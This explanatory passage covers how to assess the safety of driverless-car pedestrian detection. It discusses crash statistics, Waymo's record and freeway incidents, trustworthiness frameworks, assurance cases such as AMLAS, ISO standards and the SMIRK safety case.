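A company can also count crashes instead of testing on labelled frames. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this kind of arithmetic to self-driving cars in 2016. Americans drive nearly 100 million miles for each fatal accident, according to federal data cited by InsideEVs. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its fatal crash rate is lower than that. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour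 would need almost 14 years to cover that distance.

Proving a modest improvement takes many more miles. Suppose a fleet's true fatal crash rate is 20% below the human one. Over a distance in which human drivers would have m fatal crashes, the fleet would average 0.8m. The difference, 0.2m, has to exceed the variation expected by chance, which is about 1.64√m for a one-sided 95% test. This requires an m of about 68, which corresponds to nearly 7 billion miles, and even then the chance of demonstrating the improvement is only about half.

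### Waymo's record

Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, has driven far enough to answer some of these questions. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The table uses Waymo's published rates and reductions to compare its number of crashes with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

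| Outcome | Waymo | Expected with human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 182 | 1,023 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |
| Injury in a pedestrian crash | 7 | 93 | −93% |

Chance can't explain differences this large. Even with only three serious crashes, the 95% interval extends to about nine crashes, which would still be 85% below the human figure. The human rate for all injuries includes a correction for crashes not reported to the police, but without it the reduction would still be roughly three quarters.

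The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently checked Waymo's record in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes, over about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. The institute had to judge which crashes were serious enough to count, and included only 22% of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars. It warns that the federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion, partly because companies don't have to report their mileage.

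Waymo's record is still too short to judge deaths alone. At one fatal crash per 100 million miles, human drivers would average 2.7 fatal crashes in 271 million miles, but they would have none about 7% of the time by chance. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to report a statistically significant result for fatalities.

### The construction closures

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove onto a stretch of freeway near Burlingame, California, that was closed for construction. In a separate incident, another Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. The company said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

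These events don't contradict the crash figures, because those figures cover only surface streets. Even if they had included freeways, a car that drove through a closure without hitting anyone would have added miles but no crashes. The figures measure the harm done so far by the whole system, including the planning software and the remote staff who advise the cars, so they can't show how often perception was wrong.

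It isn't clear that perception caused these incidents. In KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026), the journalist Andrew Hawkins says one car drove through a construction site without braking and another failed to detect an officer's hand signals. A car that doesn't brake may have missed the cones, or may have detected them and planned the wrong path.

Unlike human drivers, the cars in a fleet run the same software, so if one makes a mistake, others are likely to repeat it in the same place. The three cars that entered the same closure are an example. Like consecutive video frames, cars in a fleet are not independent tests.

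Software updates also complicate the use of past miles as evidence. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June because their software had failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones. Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides from late July, but in November its cars drove into a closure again. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, said Waymo changes its software and vehicles so constantly that it is hard to draw firm conclusions from past miles. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases because separating them would weaken the statistics.

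How quickly a new release can build its own safety record depends on the type of crash being measured. In 2 million miles, human drivers would have about 7.5 injury crashes, and a release as safe as Waymo's average would have 1.3. That difference is usually enough to tell the two apart. Waymo drives millions of miles a week, but it can collect this evidence only once the release is carrying passengers. For fatal crashes, the release would need 300 million miles, more than the company's entire record through June.

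The sample size for construction closures is the number of closures the cars encounter, not the miles they drive. To show with 95% confidence that a software release enters fewer than 1 closure in 1,000, Waymo would need its cars to encounter about 3,000 separate closures without entering any.

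## Combining the evidence into a trustworthiness assessment

The company now has a predicted recall, a small labelled sample and a runtime monitor for rainy nights, and must still decide whether to offer rides. That decision depends on the whole system's trustworthiness, which is the degree to which evidence shows that the system has the qualities its users, regulators and bystanders need.

Whether users trust a system is separate from whether it is trustworthy. A passenger may trust a car that misses one pedestrian in ten, or refuse to ride in one that misses almost nobody. In *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023) propose a framework for judging trustworthiness against objective standards. They do not cover the psychology of trust, but warn that a mismatch between a system's abilities and its users' trust can have serious consequences.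 For example, a safety driver who trusts the car too much may stop watching the road.

### Eight groups of qualities

Chance and colleagues reviewed more than 60 papers and standards, collected the qualities that people expect of autonomous systems, and sorted them into eight groups, from the most objective to the most subjective. The last two columns of the table apply the groups to the company's detector, with invented ratings.

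| Group | What it covers | Question for the detector | Criticality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Doing the task without failing | Does it find people early enough for the car to stop? | High |
| Reliability | Performing consistently under stated conditions | Does it find the same person in frame after frame? | High |
| Robustness | Coping with adverse conditions, and being easy to repair or adapt | Does it work with raindrops on the lens? | High |
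| Security | Resisting attack and misuse | Could a printed pattern make it overlook someone? | Medium |
| Compatibility | Working with other systems | Does the planning software interpret its boxes correctly? | Medium |
| Usability | Being available and effective for users | None, since passengers never operate it | Low |
| Regulatability | Being easy to verify, explain and understand | Can an inspector find out why it missed someone? | Medium |
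| Ethical | Doing good, avoiding harm, treating people fairly | Does it find children and wheelchair users as reliably as other people? | High |

The groups overlap, since failing to detect a child counts against both functionality and fairness. They also come from what authors write about, which may not be what matters most for a particular system. Poor coordination in a robot vacuum cleaner can do little harm, but in a large robotic assistant it could injure someone.

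To rate criticality, the company could borrow from ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety in road vehicles. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019) explains that the standard's risk analysis combines how often people are exposed to a hazard, how severe the outcome could be and whether the driver could still prevent it. Missing a pedestrian is among the most severe hazards, and a driverless car has no driver to prevent the collision.

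### Six stages, from choosing qualities to a decision

The framework has six stages.

1. **Choose the qualities.** Regulators, developers, users and people who merely encounter the system drop the irrelevant qualities and rate the criticality of the rest.
2. **Choose standards and metrics.** Recall is an obvious metric for functionality. Fairness has no settled standard, so the company and its regulator might have to agree on a limit, such as the largest acceptable difference in recall between adults and children.
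3. **Test each quality.** One method may be enough for a quality of low criticality. For high criticality, the framework calls for several independent methods, such as formal proof, simulation and physical tests.
4. **Compare the results.** Agreement between different methods increases confidence. If two methods covered different conditions, they can't confirm each other, and their results count only as single-source evidence, which is enough only for lower-risk uses.
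5. **Display the results.** A chart shows each quality next to its required minimum. In the paper's one example, a fictitious swarm of robots does its task well but leaves too many robots idle, so the remedy is a smaller swarm.
6. **Decide.** If a quality falls below its minimum or lacks evidence, the developers change the system and assess it again. If it passes, they may still monitor it in use.

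The company can apply stages 4 and 6 to its earlier results. Its example requirement was a recall of at least 0.60 at this level of dissimilarity. The fitted curve predicted 0.63, with a band from 0.57 to 0.69, and the sample of 100 labelled pedestrians gave 0.60, with a range from 0.50 to 0.70. The two methods agree, and both ranges exclude the 0.90 measured by day. Both also extend below 0.60, so the detector fails on functionality, and the cars should stay off the road on rainy nights.

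A minimum of 0.60 would also be far too low for a driverless car. The company should instead base the minimum on the hazard, using the car's stopping distance.

For buyers and the general public, Chance and colleagues suggest a simple star rating, much like the padlock that a web browser shows for a secure page. It has three levels:

- The lowest requires one assessment method and minimum compliance with standards, and is for low-risk uses only.
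- The middle level requires one or two methods and covers low to moderate risk.
- The top level covers any risk. It requires at least two diverse methods, full compliance and extensive work to match users' trust to what the system can do.

The company's car would need the top rating.

### What each kind of evidence can support

The table lists the kinds of evidence that the company could collect.

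| Evidence | Claim it can support | Main assumption | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled daytime images | Recall and precision by day | The labels are right | Any effect of rain or darkness |
| Simulated rainy nights | The detector copes with chosen dangerous scenes | Rendered and real images affect it alike | Scenes that nobody thought to create |
| Known changes to the input | Detections survive added rain or a change in brightness | The change doesn't alter the right answer | People missed in both versions |
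| Comparison of frames, sensors or models | The outputs don't contradict each other | Errors are mostly independent | People missed by all of them |
| Dataset dissimilarity with a fitted curve | Expected recall on the new frames | Real rain lies on the same curve as artificial rain | Changes in what counts as a right answer |
| The detector's own outputs | Approximate accuracy without new labels | Confidence or box stability is related to accuracy as before | Confident mistakes |
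| Runtime monitor | The car receives a warning of some failures | The monitor has different blind spots from the detector | Failures that both share |
| Random labelled sample | Average recall on these nights, within a margin | The scenes are independent and the labels right | Rare failures |
| Driving record | How often the whole car crashes | Future software and roads resemble past ones | Perception errors that did no harm |

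Only the random labelled sample measures recall directly on real rainy nights. The company should therefore give it the most weight and use the cheaper methods to decide where to look next.

Mathematical proof is another kind of evidence. Grese and Pasareanu, in *Verification of the learned model*, describe tools that can prove that a network gives the same output for every input within a small distance of a given one. Such a proof covers every change within that distance, whereas a metamorphic test checks only a few. But if the detector misses a person in the original image, the proof guarantees only that it also misses that person in all the similar images. The proofs also usually cover only tiny changes. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, remark that a user who knows that a network tolerates pixel changes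 of less than 0.06 still knows little about how it performs in rain.

### How an assurance case is built

An assurance case, called a safety case when it concerns safety, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. It addresses whether the evidence is enough, which a table of evidence doesn't show. Engineers often draw it as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation. They put the main claim at the top and split it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for a piece of evidence to support. They attach assumptions and operating conditions to the claims that depend on them.

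The company's main claim might be "the detector finds pedestrians early enough for the car to stop on city streets in rain at night". In one branch of the argument, the company would argue that the required detection range is right, given the car's brakes and a wet road. In another, it would cite the labelled sample as evidence that the detector achieves this range, and explicitly state the assumption that the labellers found everyone. A critic can then challenge that assumption without reconstructing the whole argument.

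AMLAS, developed at the University of York, provides ready-made argument patterns for learned components in six stages: scope, requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the patterns with a road-sign detector.

The developers first work out how the detector's errors could cause harm. If it misses a stop sign, for instance, the car may enter a junction at speed. They turn these hazards into measurable requirements for the model, then specify data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. In the example, the images come from Germany but the car will drive in Britain, so the developers remove signs that British roads don't have. Too few images show heavy rain, so they add synthetic ones. During learning, they record why they chose each model and setting.

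Verification has to be independent of development, and Hawkins and colleagues want more independence for more critical models. A critical model may need a separate verification team as well as separate data. Paterson and colleagues advise testers to choose verification data with an adversarial mindset and to include more hard cases than the car would normally meet. A score on such data doesn't estimate average performance in use unless the tester reweights the results by how often each kind of case occurs, as in stratified sampling.

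In the road-sign example, an illustrative graph shows mAP falling as fog thickens, and the model stops meeting its requirement at a fog level of 0.5. If normal driving never involves thicker fog, the developers can argue that the model is robust enough. This argument requires measurements of real fog on the same scale.

The last stage covers the finished car. The car's computer needs a lighter software library that stores the network's weights less precisely, so the developers rerun the verification tests there. They also plan online monitoring, which checks the component during each drive, and offline monitoring, which checks whether the original requirements still suit the conditions in which people use the system.

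AMLAS covers only the learned component, while SACE, from the same university, covers the whole system. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) describes SACE as an eight-stage method for systems that operate in complex but known conditions. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), the third edition of UL 4600, covers how to build and evaluate a safety case for vehicles that drive without human supervision. Chance and colleagues call UL 4600 a standard of care rather than a certification procedure, so a company can follow it and still need a regulator's approval.

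### What standards and laws require

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken camera. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that can arise even when the system works as its developers built it, such as a detector overlooking a pedestrian in the rain. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, summarise the process from a draft of the standard. Developers test the hazardous scenarios they know about, search for unknown ones, and estimate how likely the car is to meet those that remain. If the remaining risk is too high, they have to change the system. Estimating how often unknown scenarios occur is much harder than estimating it for a known one, such as people in dark coats in the company's case.

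ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) is a companion document on AI in production road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), a step short of a full international standard. According to ISO, it covers the quality and completeness of data, design measures to control failures, verification and validation, and the evidence needed for an assurance argument. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) works through an example with a learned object detector.

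The draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 (ISO, 2025) is more specific about testing neural networks. Developers must choose and justify their pass marks before the assessment. They must measure how much performance drops under each disturbance, separately where possible, and under meaningful combinations. The company would therefore test darkness, rain, and rain at night. Once the network is in use, developers must regularly collect representative data and check the network's performance on it against the same pass marks, more often for riskier uses. Any pass mark based on recall therefore requires new labels for as long as the car is in service.

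The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued its first guidance on machine learning in 2021, for systems that assist a human. A second edition in 2024 added systems that work in a team with a human, and in November 2025 the agency proposed more detailed rules. Under the 2024 guidance, applicants define the operating conditions, show that their data represent those conditions, keep test data separate from training data, and record data while the system is in service. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) notes that EASA's early guidance did not explicitly mention assurance cases, although two NASA reports favoured them.

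The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI to use training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. They must also achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, tell users how accurate the system is and monitor it after sale. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even then, most of the duties won't apply directly to cars or aircraft, because the Act leaves these to their own safety laws. The EU must, however, take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it updates the rules made under those laws.

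None of these documents specifies how many labelled frames the company needs. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues observe that such standards leave each organisation to work out how to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient.

### A complete safety case for a pedestrian detector

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues did this for SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that combines radar with a learned pedestrian detector. SMIRK runs only in a simulator and is meant for country roads in daylight. Even for this narrow use, AMLAS required 34 items, including data, test results and arguments. The team also rated ten qualities by priority. Functional suitability, reliability and fairness were high priorities, while security was a low one because ISO 21448 does not cover attacks.

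The detector was allowed false detections within 80 metres in no more than 0.1% of images. On the verification data it made 330 in 158,066 images, or 0.21%. The team had therefore added a monitor, an autoencoder that rejects detections that look too unlike the training data. The monitor cut false detections to 23 but raised missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972, about nine more for each false detection removed.

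The trade can be defended because a human driver can still brake if SMIRK misses someone, but can do nothing if it brakes hard for no reason. Recall within 80 metres was still 98%, and in 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, SMIRK braked every time and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. But about half of the 330 false detections were distant children, counted as false because their boxes were too imprecise to match the label, so braking for them would have been right. In a driverless car, there would also be no human to brake for the extra pedestrians SMIRK misses.

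The overall figures also hide who the monitor rejected. The next table covers all distances, and each group includes about 67,500 pedestrians.

| Group | Missed by the detector alone | Missed with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 54 | 2,600 |
| Women | 74 | 87 |
| Children | 4,126 | 4,329 |

Men account for 92% of the additional misses. Within the range the requirements cover, nearly all the misses were men. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues treat children as the most troublesome group, but most of the missed children were more than 80 metres away, outside that range. The simulator has only a few human figures, so the appearance of one of them may explain the high number of missed men. Still, the difference is large, and fairness was a high priority for this system.

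SMIRK is also weak at detecting partly hidden pedestrians. With the monitor, it found 78% of them, but they appear in only 0.5% of the images, so they hardly affect the overall result. The team recorded this weakness in a log of known errors.

One of SMIRK's requirements seems to have changed between specification and test. The specification requires that 99% of five-frame sequences contain at most one missed detection of a pedestrian within 80 metres, but the reported results use a limit of 97%. With the monitor, 97.7% of sequences met the condition, so SMIRK passes at 97% and fails at 99%. The discrepancy may be a simple mistake, and anyone can find it because the team published the whole safety case.

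### When two methods count as one

Agreement between two tests, like agreement between two detectors, is weak evidence if they make the same mistakes. Suppose a safe detector always passes both tests, an unsafe one passes each test 20% of the time, and the company initially thinks its detector is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. After one pass, the probability that the detector is safe is 1/(1 + 0.2), or 83%. How much a second pass raises that probability depends on how strongly the tests' mistakes are correlated.

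| Correlation between wrong passes | Unsafe detector passes both | Probability of being safe after two passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 89% |
| 1 | 20% | 83% |

All three rows could have the same star rating. Chance and colleagues require diverse, independent methods for the top level but give no way to measure independence.

In the company's case, the daytime test, the fitted curve, the estimates from the detector's outputs and most kinds of monitor all depend on the same labelled daytime images. If the labellers overlooked people in dark coats, all four may look too good. A monitor and a dissimilarity measure can also fail on the same images if both use the detector's internal activations. Even the rainy-night labels could omit people if the same labellers work from the same dark images. Giving them lidar data or brightened copies would help.

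The company can also test whether its verification methods make the same mistakes. It could retrain a copy of the detector to ignore people in dark coats, then apply every method to the copy. If several methods still give it a good result, they should count as one source of evidence about that kind of failure.

*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) reports that researchers and practitioners complain of confirmation bias in assurance cases and of their poor ability to express uncertainty. The bias arises because the author of a safety case starts from the conclusion that the system is safe and looks for support. Independent verification reduces it, and so would having a second team argue that the system is unsafe.

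### Fatal weaknesses and conflicting qualities

A single rating can hide a serious weakness. If a system scores 5 out of 5 on seven qualities and 1 on robustness, its average is still 4.5. Chance and colleagues partly guard against this by setting a minimum for each quality. A system that falls below a minimum fails on that quality, however well it does on the rest. These minimums aren't enough, because a good average for one quality can still hide poor results for men or partly hidden people, as in SMIRK.

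The company can remedy this by setting a minimum for each group of people and each condition, but doing so makes false failures more likely. If it checks 20 groups and each has a 5% chance of failing through bad luck, the chance that at least one fails is 64%. The company should choose the groups in advance, based on its hazard analysis. If a group fails, the company should label more frames of that group rather than drop the requirement.

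Qualities can also conflict. A car is safest when it stands still, but it has to move to reach its destination. Chance and colleagues give the example of a market square full of pedestrians, where British drivers edge forward until people make way. They offer no general rule for such conflicts, because the right balance depends on the application and local customs.

When reducing one measurable error increases another, Paterson and colleagues suggest plotting missed signs against false detections for all the candidate models. Developers discard any model that does worse than another on both measures, choose among the rest and write down their reasons. This doesn't settle how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid missing one pedestrian, but it lets a regulator see what the company decided.

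### Assessments of real systems

Chance and colleagues' framework is a proposal, and their only worked example is the imaginary swarm. AMLAS has had more use. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* lists three published cases, none of them a vehicle on public roads: a satellite system for detecting wildfires that began as a simulated mission, an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis, and SMIRK.

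The closest thing to a test in real use comes from medicine. Paterson and colleagues report that developers applied AMLAS to a system, in clinical use and undergoing trials, that helps diagnose prostate cancer. After deployment, a hazard emerged that the original hazard analysis had not included. The system could correctly classify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the affected tissue. A test that checked only the classification would have counted this as a success. The discovery led to a re-evaluation of the hazard analysis.
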